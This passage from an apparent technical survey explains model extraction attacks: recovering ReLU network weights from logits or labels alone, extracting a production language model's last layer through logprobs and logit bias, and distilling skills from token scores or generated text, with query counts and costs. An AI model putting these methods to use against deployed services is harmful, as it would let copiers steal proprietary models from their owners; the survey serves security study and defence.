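| Liu, digits | 8 in each of 8 layers | 6,800 | 300 million | 1 h 47 min | 44,000 |
| Liu, CIFAR-10 | 8 in each of 8 layers | 25,000 | 930 million | 19 h 31 min | 37,000 |

Extracting deep networks is expensive. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the 930 million queries in the last row would have cost about $470,000, even though the network is small enough to train on a laptop. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 units per layer, accumulated rounding errors stopped the attack at the seventh layer.

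The eight-layer copies are also less complete than the percentage of recovered weights suggests. The CIFAR-10 copy has 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but nearly 98% of the network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the copy has every weight that an input depends on, and found that it did for 73% of inputs. The copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on almost exactly the same share of inputs. The input values were drawn from between −1,000 and 1,000, far beyond the range of real pixels, so the share could be quite different for photographs.

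### Unknown designs and other activation functions

All of these attacks assume that the copier knows the number and width of the original's layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, showed that a copier can work these out during the attack. The copier guesses a layer's width and moves on to the next layer. If the guess is three too large, every list of weights recovered in that next layer ends in three zeros. The team tested this on complete extractions of a range of fully connected networks.

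Convolutional networks have more design choices to recover, such as the size of the patch of the picture that each unit receives. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) infer these choices from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights, since a unit has no weights for pixels outside its patch. Recovering the weights of a network with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes, including about 17 seconds to work out the design.

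Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work for any activation function made of straight pieces, but not for smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points. Liu, Ma and colleagues list several later attacks on other functions, including one from 2025 on PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number instead of setting them to zero. Extraction attacks therefore no longer require ReLU, at least for small networks.

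### Networks that no attack can copy quickly

Some networks can't practically be copied by any query-based method, such as those described in the first section that output zero everywhere except in one tiny region. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if each input number can take p values, copying such a network with 3k units in its hidden layers can require on the order of pᵏ queries. For images with 256 values per pixel, a network with 12 units in its hidden layers (k = 4) could require on the order of 256⁴ queries, or more than four billion.

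Such a network works like a combination lock. Three ReLU units can together produce a spike at one value of one pixel. Four such groups cover four pixels, and a final unit can add the spikes and output zero unless all four occur at once. Every wrong combination gives the same output, so the copier can't tell when a guess is close.

Trained networks mostly aren't like this. Ordinary training adjusts a unit only on examples where it is active, so a unit that is almost never on learns very little. Most trained units switch on or off across large parts of the input space, where a random line is likely to cross their critical points. Researchers have observed this in the networks they tested, but nobody has proved it for trained networks in general. Milder versions of the problem do occur. In the eight-layer digit network, one weight mattered for 11% of inputs but had no effect at any critical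 point where the copier could have measured it.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. They construct two networks that differ only on inputs that solve the problem, so checking whether the networks ever differ also determines whether a solution exists. This limits verification more than copying, because an attack can recover the right weights without proving that they are right. Carlini and his co-authors could calculate an upper limit on their copies' errors because they could compare them with the original weights. A real copier can only compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

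### What the attacks require

The most demanding requirement is precision. The attacks subtract nearly equal outputs, so they typically need 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In the earlier example, a step of 0.001 produced a difference of 0.006. If the network's output is around 10, a common 16-bit format can store only multiples of about 0.008, so rounding may erase the difference. A larger step would be easier to measure but might make other units switch. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies how to recover weights from a chip's power consumption, rules out these query attacks for its own convolutional networks, partly because they use 16-bit arithmetic.

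The copier also needs the logits, or confidence scores precise enough to replace them. Carlini and his co-authors acknowledged that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack.

Finally, the copier needs to be able to send any input and change it by tiny amounts. An ordinary picture file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so even an image service that returns precise scores might not accept small enough changes.

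A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, fails nearly all of these requirements when it runs behind a commercial service:

- **Outputs.** The service returns text, sometimes with the scores of a few likely tokens, and the model usually computes with 16 bits or fewer.
- **Inputs.** Text consists of separate tokens, and there is no input a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog".
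- **Piecewise linearity.** A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and most recent language models use smooth activation functions. Their outputs therefore curve even where no unit switches.
- **Size.** At 12 queries per parameter, the lowest rate in the table, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 1.2 trillion queries. Deeper networks have needed thousands of times more per parameter.

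Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed transformers and text inputs as open problems. No theorem rules out an attack on them, but such an attack would need a different way to isolate individual weights. The final layer of a language model is an exception because it is linear and token scores can reveal information about it.

The copy is as large as the original, so a copier who wants a smaller model would still have to distil it. They would have the teacher's logits and internal activations, so they could do this almost as well as the owner, who also has the original training data.

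## Can the weights be computed from labels alone?

Labels are enough to compute the weights of small ReLU networks, but this takes far more resources than with numerical outputs. The first practical demonstration, in 2024, covered networks with at most four hidden units. By September 2026 a Japanese team had extracted trained classifiers with six hidden layers of 16 units each, using about 106 billion queries per network.

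### Bends in the decision boundary

A label has no slope, so it can't reveal a critical point the way numerical outputs do. If a small change to a picture of a dog switches an inner unit on or off, the label almost always stays "dog". The copier can detect only the inputs where the label changes. The top two logits are equal at those inputs, but that alone reveals nothing about any inner unit. As Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the teams behind four earlier attacks all regarded label-only answers as a defence.

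An attacker can get around this by using the shape of the decision boundary. As long as no unit switches, the logits are linear functions of the input, so the boundary between two classes is flat. Where the boundary crosses a unit's switching surface, those functions change and the boundary bends. In their work on labels, Carlini and colleagues call a point on such a bend a dual point, because it lies on both the decision boundary and the switching surface.

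Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, x and y, and answers A if y > ReLU(x) and B otherwise. Its one ReLU unit switches on or off along the vertical line x = 0. Most of that line can't be detected from labels. For example, the classifier answers A at both (−0.1, 3) and (0.1, 3), although the unit is off at the first point and on at the second. But the decision boundary follows y = 0 for negative x and y = x for positive x, so it has a corner at the origin, which a copier can find from labels.

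One corner gives a point on the switching line but not the line's direction. Suppose the classifier has a third answer, C, which it gives if y > ReLU(x) + 3. The boundary between A and C has another corner at (0, 3). The line through the two corners is x = 0, so the unit's weight on y and its bias must both be zero. As with critical points, the corners don't show on which side of the line the unit is active.

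### From one bend to a whole network

To find a dual point, the copier locates a point on the boundary by repeated halving, as in the label-only attack on linear models. It then takes a small random step and searches again to find a second boundary point. The copier follows the line through the two points until the boundary bends away from that line.

Next, the copier measures the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend. At (2, 2) in the example, a step of 0.01 to the right crosses the boundary, and a step of 0.01 upwards returns to it. At (−2, 0), a step to the right stays on the boundary. For a picture of 784 pixels, the copier has to run a search like this for nearly every pixel on both sides of the bend, so each dual point takes many queries.

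The copier then has to work out which dual points belong to the same unit. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface and each bend is a fold along a line. That line lies in the unit's switching plane, but the plane could still be at any angle around it. A second fold from the same unit fixes the angle. Two folds from different units almost never lie in a common plane, so the copier can test whether two folds belong to the same unit by checking whether one plane contains both. Carlini and colleagues found that rounding errors in their experiments made this test wrongly match about one pair in a million, so they looked for groups in which every dual point matched every other.

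Once the copier knows the switching plane, the direction perpendicular to it gives the unit's weights, apart from a common factor. Only the sign of that factor matters. After finding the signs, the copier moves on to the next layer, whose switching surfaces are flat in the space of the recovered layer's outputs.

A complete extraction from labels alone leaves only the overall scale unknown, as with linear models. The copier can therefore compute the original's confidence scores on every input, up to one unknown temperature.

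### A hundred thousand parameters and four hidden units

Chen and colleagues extracted a network with 100,489 parameters from its labels. It had 25,120 inputs and only four hidden units, so all but nine of the parameters were weights connecting the inputs to the hidden units. The network was untrained, and its weights were random. The attack took about 107 million queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all of a million random inputs.

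The trained networks in the same paper each had two hidden units and sorted inputs into two classes. One that distinguished birds from cats had 6,149 parameters and was 69% accurate. Extracting it took about 5 million queries.

The attack needs boundary points at which particular combinations of units are on, for example a point where only one unit in a layer is active. The copier can't see which combination applies at which point, so they try many selections of points and discard the resulting networks that don't match the original. For a network with d inputs and n hidden units in k layers, the approximate costs are

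queries: d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε)

computation: n · 2^(n² + n + k)

where ε is the precision with which the copier locates the boundary.

The number of hidden units and their arrangement in layers affect how hard a network is to extract much more than the parameter count does. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles both the parameters and the queries, but adding a fifth hidden unit to a network with four multiplies the computation by 1,280. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 128 hidden units from its logits. That network also has about 100,000 parameters, but extracting it with this attack would take a number of steps that is nearly 5,000 digits long.

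In the formula above, which comes from Chen's own analysis, the attack's query count doubles with every added unit. Carlini and colleagues, however, describe the count as polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

### Nearly a million parameters

At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented an attack that avoids this trial and error and, by their analysis, takes polynomial time. It groups dual points as described above and finds each sign by walking along the boundary.

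From a dual point, the copier moves along the boundary in both directions away from the fold until the boundary bends again. On the side where the unit is active, the unit's output changes as the copier moves, which tends to make the inputs of later units change faster. One of those later units is therefore likely to switch sooner, so the copier counts the shorter distance as a vote that the unit is active on that side. It ignores bends caused by units in layers already recovered, since they would occur whether or not the target unit was active.

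Single votes are often wrong. For a typical unit in the third hidden layer of the team's test network, later units changed faster on the active side in 82% of comparisons, but for the hardest unit this fell to 59%. If each vote is right with probability p, the chance that a majority of N votes is wrong is at most exp(−2(p − ½)²N), by a standard bound. Bringing that below 1% takes about 100 votes when p = 0.65 and about 920 when p = 0.55.

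The test network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 52% accuracy. It had 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden units, in three layers of 256 and one of 64. The first layer, which is the easiest to recover, held 84% of the parameters. The team recovered every sign correctly, and usually recovered the weights to at least 18 binary digits, or about one part in 260,000. On a 256-core server, recovering the weights took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took about 8.5.

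However, these tests relied on information a copier wouldn't have. The team calculated the boundary's direction from the network's weights instead of measuring it with queries, and assumed that they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time to group the dual points, which would have taken weeks by comparing every pair. As Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the sign tests detected switches by reading the network's internal state. The experiment is good evidence that each step works when its input is exact, but in a real attack, errors from each step carry over into later ones.

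### Units that almost never switch

The polynomial bound holds only if the copier can find dual points for every unit without too many queries. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that this becomes unrealistic in deep networks.

If a unit is on for a share p of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). This is one half for p = 0.5 and about two in a million for p = 0.999999. In the team's experiments, a unit's share of the dual points was roughly proportional to this probability. At that rate, the copier would find about 250,000 dual points for a unit with p = 0.5 for every one it found for a unit with p = 0.999999.

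The team trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the units closest to being always on or always off. The probability that such a unit was in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to see it switch grew exponentially.

A unit that is always off does no harm, but one that is always on, which the team calls persistent, affects every unit in the next layer. Its output changes with the input, so the next layer's biases can't absorb it. When the team left one persistent unit out of the ninth layer, the errors in the tenth layer's weights eventually stopped shrinking, however many dual points the team added. The errors were smaller in wider networks, but someone copying a network can't choose its width.

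This trend was measured in networks trained in one particular way, so it doesn't prove that extraction takes exponential time for trained networks in general. Carlini and colleagues also didn't prove that dual points are always easy to find. They expected failures to be rare in normally trained networks, but their network had only four hidden layers. Even in that network, some units were active so rarely that the later layers could require millions of dual points, compared with a few thousand for the early ones.

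Ito and colleagues also propose a way around persistent units, which they call cross-layer extraction. ReLU has no effect on a unit that is always on, so the unit is just a linear function that feeds into the next layer. Suppose a persistent unit computes h = 2a − b + 5 from two outputs, a and b, of the layer before it. A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(3h + 4c − 1), where c is the output of an ordinary unit. Substituting for h gives

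ReLU(6a − 3b + 4c + 14)

This later unit does switch, so the copier can find its dual points and work out the ratios 6 : −3 : 4. The first two numbers reduce to 2 : −1, which is the ratio of the persistent unit's weights. The copier then gives the copy a unit with those weights and no ReLU.

Grouping is harder here because c depends on a and b, so any two dual points appear to match. In the team's tests, sets of three or four points were enough to tell true groups from false ones. If a layer has several persistent units, the copier can recover only mixtures of their weights, but the mixtures work just as well in the copy. The team recovered these mixtures almost exactly for a layer with 13 persistent units.

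The copy is correct only while the persistent units stay on and the dead ones stay off. If everything else is exact and there are 20 such units, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of changing state, the copy would be wrong on at most about two inputs in 100 million. The team describes its own attack and the original as entirely theoretical because neither allowed for errors in measuring the dual points.

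### Extracting trained networks from outside

Carlini and colleagues later extracted an artificial network using only labels throughout. It had 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Its weights were at right angles to each other, and the team set its biases so that each unit was on for about half of the inputs. This let them find dual points at which every earlier unit was on, which trained networks rarely have. Moving from such a point towards the target unit's inactive side has no effect on later layers until an earlier unit switches, so a bend in a later layer identifies the active side without any voting.

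In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Their main advance was to find the signs from the boundary directions they had already measured, without further queries.

The direction at right angles to the boundary is a sum of contributions from the units that are on. At a bend, only the target unit's contribution appears or disappears:

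v_on = v_off + βw

Here v_on and v_off are the directions on the unit's active and inactive sides, w is its weight vector as seen from the input, and β measures its effect on the boundary. In the two-input example, w is (1, 0). On the left, the direction is (0, 1), which is at right angles to w, so the cosine between them is 0. On the right, the direction is (−1, 1) and the cosine is −0.71. The unit is active on the right, where the cosine is further from zero.

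In the first layer, this can determine the sign exactly. If the layer has 128 units and the network has 784 inputs, the direction on the inactive side is a combination of the other 127 units' weights, while the direction on the active side normally isn't. In deeper layers, the other units' weights can usually be combined to give either direction, so the copier has to compare squared cosines over many dual points.

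Trained units often have similar weights, which can hide the difference, so the team gave less importance to directions that many units share. By their estimate, for a layer of d units, the squared cosine then averages 6/d on the active side and 2/d on the inactive side. Their difference has a mean of 4/d and a standard deviation of about 8.9/d. Over N dual points, the mean is 4√N/8.9 standard errors from zero, which reaches three at N = 45.

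A test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units nearly matched this prediction. With 50 exact dual points per unit, the method found the correct sign for 506 of the 510 units tested in layers two to five. Walking along the boundary from the same points found the correct sign for 337, though that method normally needs 100 to 1,000 points per unit.

The complete attack also had to handle false groups. In deeper layers, several dual points can lie on one flat piece of the decision boundary, and the copier may then mistake the boundary's direction for a unit's weights. The team rejected candidates that matched a boundary direction they had already measured. They tested the others by predicting where else the boundary should bend and sending queries there. They used cross-layer extraction for weights that could not be recovered from the unit's own dual points.

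The table gives the results for networks with 784 inputs. The times cover computing the weights up to sign.

| Training pictures | Hidden layers | Queries | Time | Same label as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 s | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 1 h 6 min | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2 min 32 s | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 47 min | 99.7% |

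Finding the signs added less than two minutes for each network with four hidden layers. The team recovered every unit except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs.

The agreement figures come from tests on 100,000 inputs of random noise. They might be lower on real handwritten digits, because a unit that is almost never on for noise, and is therefore missing from the copy, could still respond to handwriting.

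Nearly all the queries went into collecting dual points, at about 265,000 queries each, and the times in the table exclude this stage. At 10,000 queries per second, 106 billion queries would take four months. At Google's minimum price in 2016, they would cost $53 million. The network has about 14,000 parameters, so this is 7.5 million queries per parameter, roughly 170 to 200 times the rate for the eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues extracted from logits, although those had narrower layers.

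Like the early attacks on logits, this one requires a fully connected ReLU network of known design and a copier who can submit any real numbers as inputs. The copier has to locate the boundary to many decimal places, so the network must compute with high precision internally, even though its outputs needn't be precise. Larger inputs also require more searches. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input numbers, so measuring the boundary's direction would take about four times as many searches as for a 784-pixel digit.

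## What do the token scores of a commercial language model give away?

An attacker can use precise token scores to work out the size of a language model's hidden vectors and, with more queries, most of the information in its last layer. In 2024 a team extracted that layer from one of OpenAI's models for $4. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights. By late 2026, several leading models returned no token scores.

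### Why the last layer leaks

The attacks on small ReLU networks start at the input and work forwards. With a language model it is easier to start at the output, because the last step is linear. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector g. The last layer multiplies it by a table of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · g

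The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. Each reply therefore contains 32,000 logits, but at most 8,192 numbers determine all of them.

Take a model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2, whose rows of weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts that produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) give these logits:

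| Prompt | cat | dog | rabbit | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The third row equals the second minus the first. Every further prompt would also give a combination of A and B, so a copier who sees only the logits can conclude that h is 2. The number of independent rows is called the rank. If the service returns probabilities, the copier takes their logarithms and subtracts each row's average to remove the unknown constant.

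Because of rounding errors, no row of real outputs is exactly a combination of the others. The copier therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on six open models. For five of them, including the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the estimate was within one of the true hidden size. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

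The same table also gives the weights of the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. That change stays unknown because the earlier layers could undo any reversible mixing of the h numbers. The last layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million, about 2% of the total. In the version with 65 billion weights, it is about 0.4%.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

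No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the top five probabilities, known as logprobs. It also let users add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a word. A large bias can move any token into the top five.

Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 4 and an unlikely one has −3. The copier adds 100 to the unlikely token's logit, raising it to 97, so its logprob is now 93 higher than the other token's. Subtracting the 100 gives −7, the true gap between the logits. With five visible scores, one query can compare four tokens with the most likely one, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. To find only the hidden size, h, the copier can use any subset of more than h tokens.

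The team attacked five models with OpenAI's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the typical error in the extracted weights was below 0.0007, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

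Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Hidden sizes are usually powers of two, and faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank, so they guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but this estimate is less certain than the width measurement because a mixture of experts of the same width could have many more.

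Finlayson and colleagues also found a way to recover the full scores for later prompts with fewer queries. In the four-token example, suppose a new prompt gives logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Only 1.4 × B − 0.2 × A fits both, so the logits for rabbit and fish must be 5 and 7. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, this method reduces the queries needed for each new prompt from 25,000 to about 800. This would help a copier who wants full scores for distillation, although collecting the first 4,096 outputs is still expensive.

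The set of possible outputs also works as a signature of the model. Finlayson and colleagues matched an output to the exact training checkpoint of a small open model, because even the checkpoints just before and after it could not have produced that output. Customers could use this signature to detect an unannounced update, or a company that resells someone else's open model. The signature would not identify a distilled copy, since a student learns its own last layer.

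Scores can also reveal information about the input. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top 20 logits were enough to predict attributes of the input that the question wasn't about. The predictions were better than chance with as few as 100 data points.

Neither team thought the last layer was of much direct use to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, which are not linear.

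### Which scores services still return

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defenses, the researchers recommended forbidding queries that use both the logit bias and logprobs, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack remains possible because the copier can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the answer. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. Removing the logit bias would be safer, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use it to control what a model writes.

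Providers have since restricted the scores themselves, though not steadily. In July 2025 Google officially introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, returning scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests had begun to fail. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and applied to all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). J_Kvt could still get scores from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

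GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support token scores (logprobs), according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It doesn't accept a custom temperature either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got scores from several earlier models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in tests that included switching reasoning off, but requests for more than one alternative token often failed. A user confirmed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that the older GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for the top 20 tokens. Anthropic's service has a compatibility mode for software written for OpenAI's, and the Chinese version of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field as always empty.

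Neither OpenAI's entry nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, so the restrictions may have little to do with copying.

### Regularities across longer texts

The last layer limits which combinations of scores a model can produce for a single next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar regularity across longer stretches of text. They built a table with a row for each opening, such as "The cat sat on", and a column for each pairing of a continuation, such as "the mat and", with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation.

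The last layer alone doesn't force this table to have a low rank. With a hidden size of 2,000, the columns for one continuation have a rank of at most 2,000, but the columns for ten continuations could together have a rank of 20,000. The team used up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and kept 50 likely tokens for each continuation. They tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

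In the trained models, the i-th singular value shrank roughly as 1/i^α, with α usually slightly above ½ (0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open research model). ½ is a threshold because the squares of the singular values have a finite sum only when α is larger. In that case, a fixed number of directions is enough to approximate the table to any chosen accuracy, however many openings and continuations it covers. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, so the faster decay comes from training.

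A table of low rank lets someone calculate one row from others. Golowich and colleagues expressed the row for a real opening as a weighted sum of the rows for nonsense openings made of shuffled words. They then generated text by sending the model only the nonsense openings, each followed by the text generated so far, and combining the logits with the same weights. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's predictions for the real opening than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. To find the weights, however, they had first queried the model with the real opening followed by other continuations.

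### A proof that copying can be efficient

If a limited set of rows can replace all the others, a copier might need only those rows. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm and proves that it runs in polynomial time. An earlier paper, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), studied a simpler class that includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model.

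The copier collects a set of basis openings and a set of test continuations. To predict the token after some new text, a program looks for a combination of basis openings that agrees with the text on the test continuations, and combines their logits. The copier then samples more continuations from the original and checks the predictions. If one is wrong, the copier adds that continuation to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the test set had missed. A table of rank d has only d independent directions, so there can be only about d failures for each position in the text. The finished copy is a program that generates text from the stored logits and does not contain the original's weights.

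The proof makes the strong assumption that the copier can submit any sequence of tokens and receive the logits of the entire vocabulary for the next one. Golowich and colleagues call such queries common, but commercial services have usually returned at most 20 scores. Some also add their own tokens to each prompt, so the copier can't choose the exact sequence. Samples of text can't replace the logits in general, because even a rank-2 model can encode a problem that researchers widely believe is intractable to learn from samples.

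Second, the error of the best rank-d approximation has to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, the team measured it falling as about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the models they measured, even with unlimited access to the logits.

A simplified version of the algorithm did work on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy, with a rank of 4,000, produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

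### How much top-K scores leave open

A copier who receives only the top K scores has to guess the rest. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how far apart two probability distributions can be when both are compatible with the visible scores. They measured this distance as total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any group of tokens.

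Suppose the service returns raw logits and the vocabulary has V tokens. Each of the V − K hidden tokens can have any logit up to the lowest visible one, τ. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have no probability at all. At the other, every one of them is as likely as the lowest visible token. The distance between these extremes is

U = (V − K) · exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) · exp(τ))

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. With five tokens and visible logits of 4 and 2, Z is 62.0 and the three hidden tokens can add at most 3 × 7.4 = 22.2. U is then 22.2/84.2, or 0.26. With the same two logits and a vocabulary of 151,936, it would be above 0.9999.

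Most services return normalised logprobs, which leave much less doubt. If the two visible probabilities are 0.84 and 0.11, the other tokens must share exactly 0.05. The copier doesn't know how they share it, but no two distributions that fit the visible probabilities can differ by more than 0.05. On the small mathematics model that Nie and colleagues studied, U averaged 0.908 at K = 20, while the probability of the hidden tokens averaged 0.176. With 100 raw logits, U was still 0.809. U is so large because it allows for more than 150,000 hidden tokens that are all as likely as the least likely visible one, which doesn't happen in practice.

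A copier who knows which public model the original came from can narrow the range further by assuming that fine-tuning changed the hidden logits only slightly. If no hidden logit rose by more than 1, the average U would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. But in the heavily fine-tuned mathematics model, at least one hidden logit rose by more than 5 at 21% of positions.

These limits apply separately to each position in a text. A logit bias would reveal the hidden scores directly, and low logit rank might let a copier infer some of them from other prompts.

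### Scores compared with worked solutions

Nie and colleagues also measured how much skill a student gains from each kind of answer. They made the teacher by training Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. This raised its share of correct answers from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student started from the same Qwen3-0.6B without the mathematics training. The team then calculated how much of the teacher's 40.6-point gain each student acquired. For example, a student with 26.9% correct answers had gained 22.9 points, or 56% of the teacher's gain.

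| What the student learned from | Correct answers | Share of the added skill |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K scores on mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| All scores on mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |

The top-K student was barely better than one that had no teacher, and the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. A student that learned from both generated solutions and scores reached 45.7%, which is not clearly different from the teacher's result.

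Both students that learned from scores on mathematics questions closed nearly all of the gap to the teacher's probabilities, 98% and 99%. However, the team measured this on Wikipedia text, where a student can agree with the teacher without being able to solve equations. The team also measured the gap from the student trained on Wikipedia text rather than from the untouched base model.

The more important difference is that the students saw the teacher's scores only within the questions. For a problem that begins "Tom has 3 boxes of 12 eggs", the scores show which word the teacher expects after "Tom has 3", but not that its solution would begin by multiplying 3 by 12. A generated solution shows every step. Even matching the teacher closely within solutions might not be enough, because errors accumulate. If a student chose the right token 99% of the time and every token mattered, it would complete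 a 100-token solution correctly only 37% of the time.

The experiment therefore doesn't prove that text contains more information than scores. A copier who can add each sampled token to the prompt and query again gets the scores along a whole solution, and Nie and colleagues treat that as equivalent to having the generated text. More surprisingly, full scores on the questions alone passed on 56% of the skill. This may be because the student started from the teacher's own base model, so matching small changes in the scores moved its weights in a similar direction, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

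Students that matched the teacher less closely sometimes learned more. One student trained on top-K scores for Wikipedia text gained 28% of the skill, even though it matched the teacher's probabilities worse than the student without a teacher did. Another matched them much better but gained only 7%. In a related test, the first student's training method led to more frequent agreement with the teacher's most likely token, which may matter more for solving problems than matching the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

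It is also unclear how much of the 96% came from the teacher, because the teacher had learned from public solutions written by people and the team did not train a student on 2,000 of those for comparison. The results differed on short programming problems, where top-K scores passed on 46% of the added skill and full scores 44%, so hiding most of the scores made no clear difference. Generated programs passed on 100%.

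The team measured skill only on one small model and students of the same size. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, they measured only how well the probabilities matched on Wikipedia text. Training on the full scores helped a little, while both top-K methods did worse than training without a teacher.

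## How much of a language model's ability can be copied from its text?

A copier can reproduce a narrow skill almost completely from text alone, given enough examples or a student model that already has the necessary background. Copying everything a chatbot can do is much harder. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT picked up its style but hardly any of its knowledge. In 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on the written reasoning of a large one, and some of them acquired most of its skill in competition mathematics with at most a twentieth of its parameters.

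### A label for every token

A language model draws its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product with one factor for each of its n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A student trained on the teacher's answer y to a prompt x minimises −ln p(y | x), the sum of −ln p over the answer's tokens. Each term is the ordinary classification loss, with the teacher's token as the correct class. Training on generated text is therefore the same label-only copying that works on image classifiers, except that one query returns hundreds or thousands of labels.

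If the teacher samples each token from its predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, a student trained on enough of the text also learns roughly how likely each token was.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out this kind of training for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability q for every possible translation:

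loss = −Σ q(y | x) · ln p(y | x)

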